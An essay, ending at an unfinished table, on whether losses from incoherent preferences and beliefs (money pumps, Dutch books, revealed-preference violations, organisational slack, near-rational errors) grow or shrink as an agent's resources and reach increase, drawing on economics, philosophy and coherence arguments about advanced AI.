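# Whether the Cost of Incoherence Shrinks or Grows as an Agent's Resources and Reach Increase

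## What incoherence is and how it can cost an agent

An agent, such as a person, company or computer program, is incoherent when its preferences or beliefs conflict, so that no single scale of value and set of probabilities fits all its choices. Economists and philosophers study incoherence mainly to work out what rational choice requires, but it can also lead an agent to give up things it values and get nothing in return.

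The clearest case of incoherence is a preference cycle, which means preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gives an example in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the online reference site Arbital. A traveller in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. In San Francisco the traveller would rather be in San Jose, and in San Jose would rather be in Berkeley, and pays another $50 for each ride. The traveller has then spent $150 to return to the starting point. Each ride seemed worth the fare at the time, and a traveller with the same preferences would pay for a fourth.

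The round trip costs someone with $1,500 a tenth of everything they have, but it costs someone with $15 million only a thousandth of one percent. However, the richer traveller can afford to keep repeating the trip, may run a company that makes the same circular choices about factories instead of taxis, and is a more attractive target for anyone who notices the habit. So it isn't obvious whether the cost of incoherence shrinks or grows as an agent gets richer and does more.

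### Expected utility and its four axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard account of what a coherent agent looks like. The agent's utility function, u, gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Each option X gives each outcome o some probability p(o). The expected utility of the option is the sum, over all outcomes,

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

and the agent takes the option with the highest sum. An even chance of something worth 10 or something worth 2 comes to 6, so the agent takes that gamble over a sure 5. It need not do this arithmetic, or any arithmetic. The theory requires only that its choices come out as if it had.

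Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, derives the theory, for gambles with a finite number of outcomes, from four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and another is bad enough to lose to it.
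- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it keeps that preference when the same chance of some third outcome replaces part of each.

Ordinary people break all four. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and isn't indifferent between them either, breaks completeness. Gustafsson's case against transitivity is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. If the drinker takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same, and the sweeter cup whenever it isn't, the result is a full cycle: one lump over two, two over three, three over one. Continuity fails for a person who wants a second candy bar but would accept no chance of sudden death, however small, to get it. (Many people would say this of themselves, and then cross a road to reach the shop.)

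People violate independence in the Allais paradox, an experiment on choices between gambles. In the version Yudkowsky uses in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and the player wins nothing if it lands heads. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first, so no utility function can satisfy both.

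### Money pumps, Dutch books and dominated strategies

A strategy is dominated when another available strategy does better by the agent's own standards, however much weight it gives each thing it wants. Staying in Berkeley dominates the taxi tour because the traveller ends up there either way and would rather keep the $150.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it started but poorer. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a newly hired academic holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. They would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because the extra prestige costs only a little money, and for the same reason they prefer the full professorship to the associate post. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the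 academic has lost $60 and holds the original contract again, so the dean can repeat the offers.

An academic who sees the whole scheme coming can stop it. They know that a second swap would lead to a third and so back to the full professorship, so they pay once, take the assistant post they prefer, and leave. Gustafsson therefore puts the offers in a different order. The dean first offers to go away for $20, leaving the academic with the full professorship. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer a swap to the associate post, and if they refuse that too, a swap to the assistant post. The academic can foresee that at the last step they would take the assistant post over the full professorship. They prefer the associate post to the assistant one, so they would accept the associate post at the step before. The choice at the start is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship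 less $20, and they prefer the latter. Their foresight thus leads them to pay $20 to keep a post they already had. Gustafsson insists on cases in which the agent knows the full set-up in advance, because losing to somebody who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. It exploits incoherent beliefs in the way a money pump exploits incoherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example. Someone believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its denial also to degree 0.51. They will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 and exactly one of them will pay $1, so the buyer loses two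 cents either way.

Most incoherent beliefs are harder to spot than that. Yudkowsky supposes a market-maker who prices event Q at 60%, event R at 70% on the condition that Q happens, and both together at 20%. Each price looks reasonable alone, but the first two imply 42% for the third. A bettor who sells the market-maker ten $1 tickets on each of the first two and buys ten of the third makes $4 if Q doesn't happen and $1 if it does, whether or not R happens. The Dutch Book theorem generalizes this result: if betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees the bettor a profit. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the odds obey those laws and the bets are of a suitably restricted kind.

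Writers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Those on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent whose choices don't fit expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any such theorem exists, and Yudkowsky describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. The result that leads from the four axioms to expected utility involves no trades or losses, so the losses have to come from a separate argument for each axiom, and some of these arguments are weaker than others. The person who can't compare apples with oranges might swap an apple for an orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple, but nothing compels the second swap, and a careful person can decline the first. Gustafsson does construct a pump that compels the loss,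 but it requires several further assumptions about how a rational agent treats its own later choices. For continuity he has only something close to a money pump, in which the candy-bar eater will pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily tiny risk of death. That may be strange, but it is not a sure loss. Preference cycles and bad betting odds are the safe examples of incoherence that leads to losses, while an agent that merely leaves some pairs of options unranked may never lose anything by it.

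### Three routes to a loss

The dean's victim loses because another party exploits the inconsistency. To do this, the other party must know the agent's preferences, control the things it wants and be free to deal with it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who did much to bring these arguments into discussions of AI, says in his conference talk on AI "drives", Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, that adversaries gain by finding an agent's irrationalities and taking its money. How often anyone finds a real money pump is a separate question.

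An agent can also undo its own work without an adversary. The taxi example descends from one in Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), where a driver loops from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back, wasting time and energy. Omohundro also recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. The Allais preferences produce similar waste on a small scale. Suppose a person with these preferences has a switch that selects between the two gambles and costs a penny to throw. Before the coin toss, they pay to set it to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they face the original choice, in which they prefer the certain million, so they pay a second penny to set it back. Organisations do this on a larger scale. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced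 AI?* (2021) imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything, trying to expand into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its central business the next.

The remaining way an incoherent agent can lose is by paying different prices for the same good. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, Robert, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. He can fund a liver transplant for $1 million, which saves one life, a dialysis machine for $100,000, which saves three, and hygiene training for nurses for $10,000, which saves an expected hundred. If he funds only the transplant, he saves one person with money that could have saved an expected 103 and left $890,000 over. This kind of loss is the easiest to miss because nobody cheated Robert, he reversed no decision, and his books balance. He lost only what the money could have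 done elsewhere. Robert can consistently value some lives above others, for example by counting one child as equal to five grandparents, as long as he uses the same ratio in every decision. If he doesn't, he could have saved more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

### Resources, reach and stakes

Calling an agent more powerful can mean that it has more resources, wider reach or higher stakes, and each may affect the cost of incoherence differently. Resources are the money, computing power, time and materials the agent can use. Reach is how many decisions, options and other parties it deals with. Stakes are how much depends on a single decision.

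Resources and reach often rise together, but not always. A lottery winner who keeps the same flat and the same habits has gained resources but hardly any reach. A market-maker with little capital may have great reach, because it quotes thousands of prices to anyone who wants to trade. A patient choosing between two operations has neither money nor many decisions to make, but this one matters enormously. The traveller's loss depends on the fare and the number of laps, the academic's on how many deans approach, and Robert's on how much of his budget he spends at inconsistent prices.

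### A fault in reasoning and a cost

Much of the philosophical literature is about whether incoherence is irrational, rather than what it costs the agent. Gustafsson states that his argument against cyclic preferences does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects. In his view, if a set of preferences would force an agent into a sure loss in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, however unlikely that loss is. Christensen's *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) takes a similar line on beliefs. Christensen points out that no clever bookies know his degrees of belief and can make him bet, so vulnerability to a Dutch book is no real practical liability. He then imagines beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If they thought P more likely than "P or Q", their beliefs would be defective, though nobody could take anything from them. The Stanford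 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books adds that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, and that it would be sure to gain if a bookie took the opposite side of each bet in the Dutch book.

That seems right, and it means that proving an agent irrational doesn't show whether it will lose money. An agent may reason badly all its life without losing any. The question about greater resources and reach is how they affect these losses.

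The best-known claim on that question is from Omohundro (2013), who holds in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system whose resources grow will keep redesigning itself and so become "more and more rational", because every irrationality it finds is a chance to do better. This prediction implies that losses from incoherence shrink as resources grow because the incoherence goes away, and it assumes that the losses are worth the effort of removing. In the earlier talk, he added the condition that removing an irrationality must not take too many resources.

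AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts that incoherence creates some pressure towards coherence but suspects that the pressure is often too weak to matter. For an agent to reform itself, it has to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to put the problem ahead of others, be able to alter its own preferences, and take the loss as a reason to do so. The last condition might not hold, because an agent that liked every trade in the circle might conclude that losing the money was good. On this view, an agent with plenty of resources has little reason to fix a cycle that costs it $150 a year. Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to look coherent to human observers, but he allows on Arbital that harmless inconsistencies might survive because fixing them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computing power. The two sides therefore disagree about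 the size of the loss, and AI Impacts admits that it is unclear what can be said in general about the strength of the pressure.

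## Measuring the loss against what the agent has

A rich agent can lose more money to its inconsistencies than a poor one and still lose a smaller share of what it owns. A company with $10 billion that wastes $1 million on circular decisions loses thousands of times as much money as the traveller did on the taxi tour, but only a hundredth of one percent of its resources. People who agree on these facts can therefore disagree about whether incoherence costs more or less as agents grow, depending on whether they measure the loss in dollars or as a share of the agent's resources.

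### The scaling exponent

A simple formula helps to keep the cases apart. Let W be the agent's resources and L its loss from incoherence over some fixed period, such as a year, and write

L = kW^a

where k is a constant and a is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss grows as resources grow. Dividing by W gives the share lost, kW^(a−1). The share falls as the agent gets richer if a is below 1, stays constant if a is exactly 1, and rises if a is above 1. The formula is a device for sorting cases and not an empirical law, and a real agent is unlikely to keep the same exponent all the way from its first thousand pounds to its billionth.

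| Kind of loss | Agent with £1,000 | Agent with £1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum (a = 0) | £3, or 0.3% | £3, or 0.0000003% |
| Grows with the square root of resources (a = 0.5) | £1, or 0.1% | £1,000, or 0.0001% |
| Fixed share (a = 1) | £1, or 0.1% | £1 million, or 0.1% |
| Grows faster than resources (a = 1.2) | £1, or 0.1% | £16 million, or about 1.6% |

The fixed £3 could come from an agent that goes once round a cycle of three trades, pays £1 for each, and then stops. An agent that manages its whole budget in the same muddled way at every size would probably lose a fixed share. An exponent above 1 requires something extra that comes with size, such as more people trying to exploit the agent. Such an exponent can't hold indefinitely, because the agent in the bottom row would lose everything it had at a billion billion pounds.

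When the exponent lies between 0 and 1, both opinions about rich agents are correct. In the square-root case, the billionaire loses a thousand times as much money as the poorer agent, but a share of its wealth only a thousandth as large. Omohundro's prediction that growing systems will remove their own irrationalities is stronger than either opinion, because it implies a negative exponent, at least eventually, so the loss would shrink even in pounds.

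If the loss is L₁ with resources W₁ and L₂ with resources W₂, the exponent a between the two levels is log(L₂/L₁) divided by log(W₂/W₁). For example, if a firm's budget grows tenfold and its waste grows fivefold, a is about 0.7. That number is hard to interpret because a firm with ten times the budget probably also has more suppliers and bigger projects, and the exponent then mixes the effects of resources, reach and stakes.

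### What the lost money was worth

Even a correct figure in pounds leaves open how much the loss matters to the agent. Most people get less out of an extra pound the more pounds they already have. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, u(W) = ln W, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Losing £3 out of £1,000 then costs ln 1,000 − ln 997, which is about 0.003 units of utility. Losing £3 out of £1 billion costs about 0.000000003 units, and a billionaire would have to lose £3 million to be as badly off as the poorer person is without their £3. More generally, losing a share s of one's wealth costs −ln(1 − s) whatever the wealth was. For an agent with logarithmic utility, then, the share lost is the right thing to look at. (The same logarithm governs long-run growth rates when losses repeat.)

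Some agents have goals for which each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Suppose a charity can save a life for £3,000 however much it spends. If it wastes £3,000, one more person dies, whether its budget is £1 million or £1 billion. Robert, the hospital administrator, is an agent of this kind. In practice the cheapest ways of saving lives run out, so a very large charity would get less for its last pound than for its first. But the value of an extra pound probably falls more slowly for such a charity than for a person buying things for themselves.

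A single expression covers both cases. If the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to W^(−η), a small loss L costs the agent roughly

value lost = kW^(a−η)

up to a choice of units. Constant marginal value means η = 0 and logarithmic utility means η = 1. The square-root loss in the table (a = 0.5) is therefore a thousand times worse for the richer agent if marginal value is constant, and a thousand times less bad if utility is logarithmic. With η = 2, even the loss that rises from 0.1% to 1.6% of resources matters less to the billionaire. So a claim that wealth makes incoherence cheap rests on two assumptions, one about how losses grow and one about what the agent wants, and people who make the claim about their own spending money may be taking the second for granted.

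### Measuring inconsistency from purchases

Economists have measured real people's inconsistency by looking at what they buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the first is *revealed preferred* to the second. Such preferences can form a cycle, just as stated ones can. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out these cycles. If a chain of purchases reveals that basket x is at least as good as basket y, the shopper must not buy y when x is strictly cheaper. The economist Sidney Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits some continuous utility function, in which more is always better, exactly when it satisfies GARP.

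Suppose tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2 in January, and a shopper buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. In February tea costs £2 and coffee £1, and the shopper buys four packets of tea and two of coffee. Each basket costs £10 in the month it is bought but would cost only £8 at the other month's prices. Each month, then, the shopper passed up the other month's basket even though it was cheaper, so no utility function of that kind fits both purchases.

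Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how bad this is. Every budget is multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1, and basket x counts as revealed preferred to basket y only if the reduced budget would still have bought y. This means e(p·x) ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. At e = 0.9 the shopper has £9, so the £8 basket still counts and the contradiction stands. At e = 0.8 the £8 basket uses up the whole reduced budget, so it is no longer strictly cheaper and the contradiction disappears, which makes the index 0.8.

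*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) shows that when a shopper's Afriat index is 0.9, some utility function exists on which they never overspent by materially more than 10% on any occasion. On every such function, they overspent by about that much at least once. The index is therefore a charitable measure of waste on the shopper's worst occasion, and the waste on all the other occasions could be much smaller. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) repeats a common but less careful reading, that at an index of 0.95 it is as if the consumer threw away 5% of their budget.

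Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure instead what an exploiter could take. An arbitrageur who knew the shopper's plans could buy the February basket at January prices and the January basket at February prices, for £8 each, while selling the shopper what they wanted for £10 each time. The arbitrageur ends with no goods and a profit of £4. For a cycle of n purchases, the money pump index divides that profit by what the shopper spent on them:

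MPI = Σ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ·xᵏ

where k runs from 1 to n and the purchase after the last is the first again. In the example this is (2 + 2)/(10 + 10), or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues stress that the arbitrageur is imaginary, but the shopper can still waste real money. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that, in this kind of example, the shopper could have had the same two baskets for less by buying them in the other order. Here that would have saved £4. Their own measure is the total amount that the best such reordering would save. They prove that, if utility is linear in money, this amount equals the least utility the shopper can have wasted.

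Polisson and Quah give the case of a shopper who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost £1, and two units of each when both cost £2. Swapping the baskets would save £2, so Lanier and colleagues would count a loss. But the purchases satisfy GARP, and the efficiency index is 1, its maximum, because the larger basket was beyond the shopper's budget on the first occasion. Polisson and Quah think this is the right result, since the second purchase might be for a festival, when people want more food even at higher prices. The shopper has wasted £2 only if the goods and the money were worth the same to them on both occasions.

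The two indices can differ widely even for purchases that violate GARP. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases. In the first two, the shopper passes over a bundle that costs exactly as much as the one chosen, and in the third, the bundle passed over is much cheaper. With one choice of numbers, the shopper spends £1.20 in all and an arbitrageur could take 99p of it, so the money pump index is over 80%. But trimming the budgets by any amount breaks the ties and therefore the cycle, so the efficiency index is still 1, which on its own would suggest that almost nothing is wrong.

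### How much real shoppers lose

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of grocery records from 494 households in a Midwestern American city. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 of the households made choices that contradicted their choices in other periods. The typical index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213.

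The 6% loss applies only to spending in the periods that conflict. The median number of conflicting pairs was two, out of a possible 325. Six percent of two months' spending is about $26, so two separate pairs come to roughly $51 out of two years' food spending of about $5,500. On this rough calculation the household loses a little under 1%, and some of that loss may not be real. The prices were shelf prices, which are wrong for anyone with a coupon, and errors of that size could explain every violation found. But the test used to show this seldom rejects consistency. The assumed error had to be cut to a fifth before the test rejected even 5% of cases.

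More recent figures for the efficiency index are similar. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) found an average of 0.881 in an experiment with Dutch households. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the monthly meat and vegetable purchases of 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Their average was 0.946, and 15.5% of them had no contradictions. The same customers also made 22 small investment decisions in an experiment, where their average was almost the same, at 0.941. But a customer's score in the shop didn't predict their score in the experiment. This makes it hard to estimate an agent's total loss by measuring its incoherence in one setting and multiplying by its total wealth.

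### Why the indices cannot show absorption

If the tea and coffee shopper buys a million times as much of everything on both occasions, the arbitrageur's profit rises from £4 to £4 million and spending rises from £20 to £20 million, but the efficiency index is still 0.8 and the money pump index is still 20%. This is sensible for measures of inconsistency, but it means we can't tell from either index alone whether a rich agent absorbs its losses more easily. The total that Lanier and colleagues calculate does grow with the budget, but we would have to compare it with the agent's wealth to judge how easily the agent absorbs the loss.

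The missing quantity is how much of its resources the agent commits to the inconsistent choices:

share lost = (loss / spending) × (spending / resources)

A money pump index gives the first factor for the purchases it covers. The second depends on the agent's spending habits. A household that becomes ten times richer doesn't buy ten times as much food, so even if it shops as inconsistently as before, its grocery losses take a smaller share of its resources. An investment fund that becomes ten times richer may well invest ten times as much, in which case the share stays the same. If the first factor is constant, the scaling exponent equals the exponent with which spending grows with resources.

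Echenique and colleagues found a higher index among poorer households, as well as among older, smaller and less educated ones. The richer households' choices therefore conflicted less severely relative to what they spent. This doesn't show that wealth reduces the cost of incoherence, because the index doesn't measure whether the same conflict would hurt a rich household less. A comparison between different households also can't show whether money made anyone more consistent.

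An agent that is quickly getting richer could also seem to become coherent only because its budget is growing. Suppose the tea and coffee shopper becomes a hundred times richer between January and February and now buys (400,200) for £1,000. At January's prices that basket would have cost £800, far more than the shopper's £10 budget, so the two purchases no longer conflict. The efficiency index rises to 1 and the money pump index falls to zero, although the shopper divides the money between tea and coffee exactly as before. When budgets change much more than prices do, purchases are unlikely to conflict.

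A good score can be uninformative in other ways. When Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided the same households' budgets at random, only three or four in 494 contradicted themselves, far fewer than the real households. Checking thoroughly also gets harder as the number of decisions rises. With 26 periods there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the researchers looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the mean and median index are computationally hard to find, which makes them impractical for large datasets. An agent with very wide reach could have expensive cycles that neither it nor anyone else is able to list.

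### Dividing a Dutch book by the stakes

The loss from incoherent beliefs also has to be measured against something, because whoever exploits them chooses the size of the bets. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.6 will pay 60p for a £1 ticket on each, and so lose 20p whatever happens. With £1 million tickets they would lose £200,000, though their beliefs would be no more incoherent.

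The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane deal with this by dividing the guaranteed loss by a measure of the stakes. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998) sets out the idea, and *Measures of incoherence* (2002) develops it. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio an opponent can achieve by choosing the bets. In this example, the opponent does best with two tickets of equal size. If one ticket is worth at least one and a half times as much as the other, the sure loss disappears.

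There are several reasonable ways to measure the stakes. One is the face value of the tickets. Another is the escrow, meaning the money that one side must set aside to cover the most it could lose on each bet. The believer could lose 60p on each ticket and the opponent 40p. One can then add the figures for the two bets together or take the larger. The same 20p loss gives all these rates:

| Measure of the stakes | Adding the two bets | Taking the larger bet |
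|---|---|---|
| Face value (£1 each) | 10% | 20% |
| Believer's escrow (60p each) | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Opponent's escrow (40p each) | 25% | 50% |

Saying that someone's beliefs are "10% incoherent" means little without the divisor. Schervish and colleagues see some mathematical advantages in face value but continue to use all three divisors. The escrows are easier to interpret in terms of money. Dividing by the believer's escrow gives the believer's rate of loss on what they put up, and dividing by the opponent's escrow gives the opponent's rate of profit.

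The amount by which the beliefs add up to more than 1 doesn't determine the rate either. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), by the same three statisticians, compares two people betting on three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. One person gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The other gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 1.5, but an opponent can make a profit of a third of their own escrow from the first person, and three-sevenths from the second by betting only on the first two outcomes.

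Respectable professional habits can be incoherent by this measure, though perhaps only slightly. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician who always tests a hypothesis at the 5% level, however noisy the data. Preferring 5% to 10% when the data are fairly precise implies a probability of at least 72% for the hypothesis, but preferring 5% to 1% when the data are noisier implies at most 70%. An opponent can combine these preferences into a sure loss of about 2.4% of the statistician's escrow.

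None of these rates depends on the bettor's total wealth, and multiplying every bet by the same number leaves them all unchanged. The share of wealth lost also depends on how much of it the person bets. Someone who spends 1% of their wealth on the two 60p tickets loses a sixth of that 1%, or about 0.17% of their wealth. If they become ten times richer and keep betting the same sum, the share falls to about 0.017%, but if they raise their bets in proportion to their wealth, it stays at about 0.17%.

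## How spare resources absorb inconsistent choices

One view is that wealth makes incoherence less harmful, because an agent with plenty to spare can make conflicting choices, cover the losses from all of them and carry on. The agent may even become less consistent as it gets richer, since an agent with enough for everything has no pressing need to decide what matters most.

### Slack in organisations

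Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that spare resources absorb inconsistent choices in firms. In their account, people have goals, but organisations have none of their own. A firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers who want different things, and it holds together as long as each of them gets enough to stay. Suzuki's work on innovation quotes their definition of organisational slack as the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to keep the coalition together.

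Suppose a furniture maker takes in £10 million a year and needs £9 million to pay its bills and stop anyone from leaving. The sales department wants forty finishes on every table because customers like a choice. The factory wants long runs of identical tables because changing the machines over is slow. The firm can satisfy both by making long runs in all forty finishes and storing whatever doesn't sell, at a cost of £500,000 a year. With £1 million of slack, it can pay for the storage and never settle whether variety matters more than cheap production. If revenue falls to £9.3 million and other costs stay the same, the remaining £300,000 of slack won't cover the storage, and the firm has to choose between them.

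Slack therefore lets a firm meet conflicting demands without ranking them, and a business can go on like this for decades. But the warehouse still costs £500,000, because slack helps the firm survive the loss without reducing it.

The unsettled conflict also leaves the furniture maker less protected against bad luck. Keeping the warehouse halves the fall in revenue it can survive before it has to change something, from £1 million to £500,000. In practice it would probably start economising earlier. Cyert and March expected firms to build up slack in good years and find savings in bad ones, so the same firm could be less consistent when it is rich than when it is poor.

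Management researchers have long disagreed about whether slack does more good than harm. In *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, Bradley (2010) describes one camp that holds slack hurts performance by allowing mismatches in a firm's strategy and structure to persist, and another that holds it helps by making cooperation easier, leaving room for experiments and cushioning outside shocks. The results are mixed, and researchers have partly reconciled them by fitting a curve instead of a straight line, which lets the effect of extra slack depend on how much the firm already has.

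Many managers sided with the first camp. The Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes how, as Japanese production methods spread to the West, managers learned to treat slack as "organizational fat" and cut it. Their supply chains became cheaper to run, but the parts depended more on one another. A furniture maker that followed this advice would have to settle the argument about finishes at once, and would have less slack to absorb a bad choice.

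### Small errors near the best choice

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made a more exact argument in 1985. They called behaviour *near-rational* when it falls short of the best choice but the person loses very little by it, and they pointed out that small departures from the best choice cause smaller losses than they appear to.

Suppose a café pays £1 for each cup of coffee and would sell 500 − 100p cups a day at a price of p pounds. Its daily profit is

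(p − 1)(500 − 100p)

which reaches a maximum of £400 at a price of £3. At £3.10 the profit is £399. A price that is 10p too high or too low costs the café £1, one that is 20p out costs £4, and one that is 30p out costs £9. Doubling the error makes it four times as expensive. By the same rule, an error a tenth of the size costs only a hundredth as much.

The same thing happens near the top of any smooth curve. Let f(x) be the payoff from choosing x, and let x* be the best choice. The curve is flat at x*, so a small step of size e in either direction costs roughly

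loss ≈ ½ |f″(x*)| e²

where f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. For the café |f″| is 200, which gives a loss of 100e².

Suppose the café has two managers who work alternate days in the same conditions. One charges £2.90 and the other charges £3.10. No single view of the market makes both prices best, so the pricing is inconsistent, and this reduces the café's profit by 0.25%. Anyone who compared the prices would see the inconsistency, but an accountant probably wouldn't notice such a small loss.

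This makes the loss small, but it doesn't yet make it proportionally smaller as the agent grows. A chain of a thousand such cafés would lose £1,000 a day out of £400,000, which is the same quarter of one percent. In the formula L = kW^a, k is small but the exponent a is still 1.

The result is better if the errors stay the same size in pounds while the budget grows. Take someone who gets the same value from food as from going out, with logarithmic utility for each, and who should therefore split £100 a week evenly between them. If they put £10 too much into one, they end up as well off as if they had divided £98 correctly, so the mistake costs them about £2. With £1,000 a week and the same £10 mistake, the loss is only 20p. In general it is about 2e²/W, where W is the budget and e is the misplaced sum. If e grows in proportion to W^b, then

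L ∝ W^(2b−1)

and everything depends on b. Mistakes of a fixed size (b = 0) give a scaling exponent of −1, so the loss shrinks even in pounds. This is as good a result as the absorption view could ask for. Omohundro's prediction of shrinking losses relies on agents repairing themselves, whereas this person is as muddled as ever. But if the mistakes grow in proportion to the budget (b = 1), the person with £1,000 misplaces £100 and loses about £20, the same 2% as before.

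A recent theorem supports the idea that slight incoherence does slight damage. Chambers and Echenique (2025) show in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* that if preferences nearly satisfy an axiom such as independence, the utility function that describes them is close to a standard one, and how close depends on the size of the violation. Someone with very mild Allais preferences would therefore choose much as an expected-utility maximiser does.

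No utility function describes a preference cycle, so neither the theorem nor the argument about flat curves applies to one. The café's curve is flat at £3 because a slightly higher price loses about as much in sales as it gains on each cup. The traveller on the taxi tour has no gain to offset the fares and loses all three in full. If they cared a tenth as much about each move and would pay only $5 a ride, the lap would cost $15 instead of $150, which is a tenth as much, not a hundredth. A rich traveller can still absorb the fares, but only because $150 is a small part of their wealth.

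Akerlof and Yellen wanted to explain recessions, so they were more interested in how errors that do little harm to whoever makes them can harm other people. If many firms leave their wages and prices unchanged after demand changes, each loses very little, but the economy can lose a noticeable amount of output and employment. So an agent that easily absorbs the losses from its own inconsistency may still be imposing larger losses on others, which won't appear in its own accounts.

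### Boards and governments that can go in circles

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales doubts that competition has removed incoherence from the most successful organisations. He observes that companies are under strong commercial pressure to decide well, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a preference cycle even when every director is consistent. If incoherence did companies serious harm, one would expect competition to have removed it.

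Suppose a board has money for a new factory, a new product or a dividend, and its three directors rank them like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Dividend | Factory | Product |
| Bob | Factory | Product | Dividend |
| Carol | Product | Dividend | Factory |

Alice and Bob rank the factory above the product, Bob and Carol rank the product above the dividend, and Carol and Alice rank the dividend above the factory. The board decides by majority vote, so its preferences form a cycle.

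In Bales's example, a democracy's preferences are inconsistent because they change when a new party takes office, not because of how votes add up. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. British steel policy went through similar reversals. The government nationalised most of the industry in 1951, sold most of it back during the 1950s, nationalised it again in 1967 and privatised it in 1988. These reversals must have been expensive, but Britain remained a rich country throughout. Bales concludes that either such inconsistencies do little harm in practice or the procedures that produce them have benefits that offset the harm. He presents this argument as only suggestive.

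The board example is suggestive, but it leaves out how seldom a board would vote its way back to where it started. The directors have to disagree in exactly the pattern that produces a cycle, and somebody has to keep reopening the question. A board that has approved a factory doesn't usually vote a month later on whether to swap it for a dividend, and construction soon begins. Ordinary procedure may be preventing most of the loss. The examples are also weak evidence that wealth matters. Village cricket clubs vote by majority too, and they survive without large reserves, so majority voting may do little harm to any organisation, not just those with enough resources to absorb its mistakes.

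### Whether scarcity makes people more consistent

If slack lets a firm avoid ranking its aims, a shortage should force it to rank them, and the same could be true of people. *Scarcity Frames Value* (Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan, 2015) tested whether people who are short of money value things more consistently.

The main test was a puzzle by the economist Richard Thaler. Participants imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch them a bottle of their favourite beer. They had to name the most they would pay. Some read that the friend would buy it from a fancy resort hotel, and others from a run-down grocery shop. People usually offer more for the hotel's beer, although the beer and the beach are the same in both versions. Someone who would pay the hotel $6 but the shop only $4 will go without a beer if the shop charges $5, even though they would have paid the hotel that much.

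The researchers ran the test three times and divided the participants into higher and lower earners at the median income, adjusted for household size. They excluded a few implausible answers.

| Participants | Higher earners, hotel | Higher earners, shop | Lower earners, hotel | Lower earners, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
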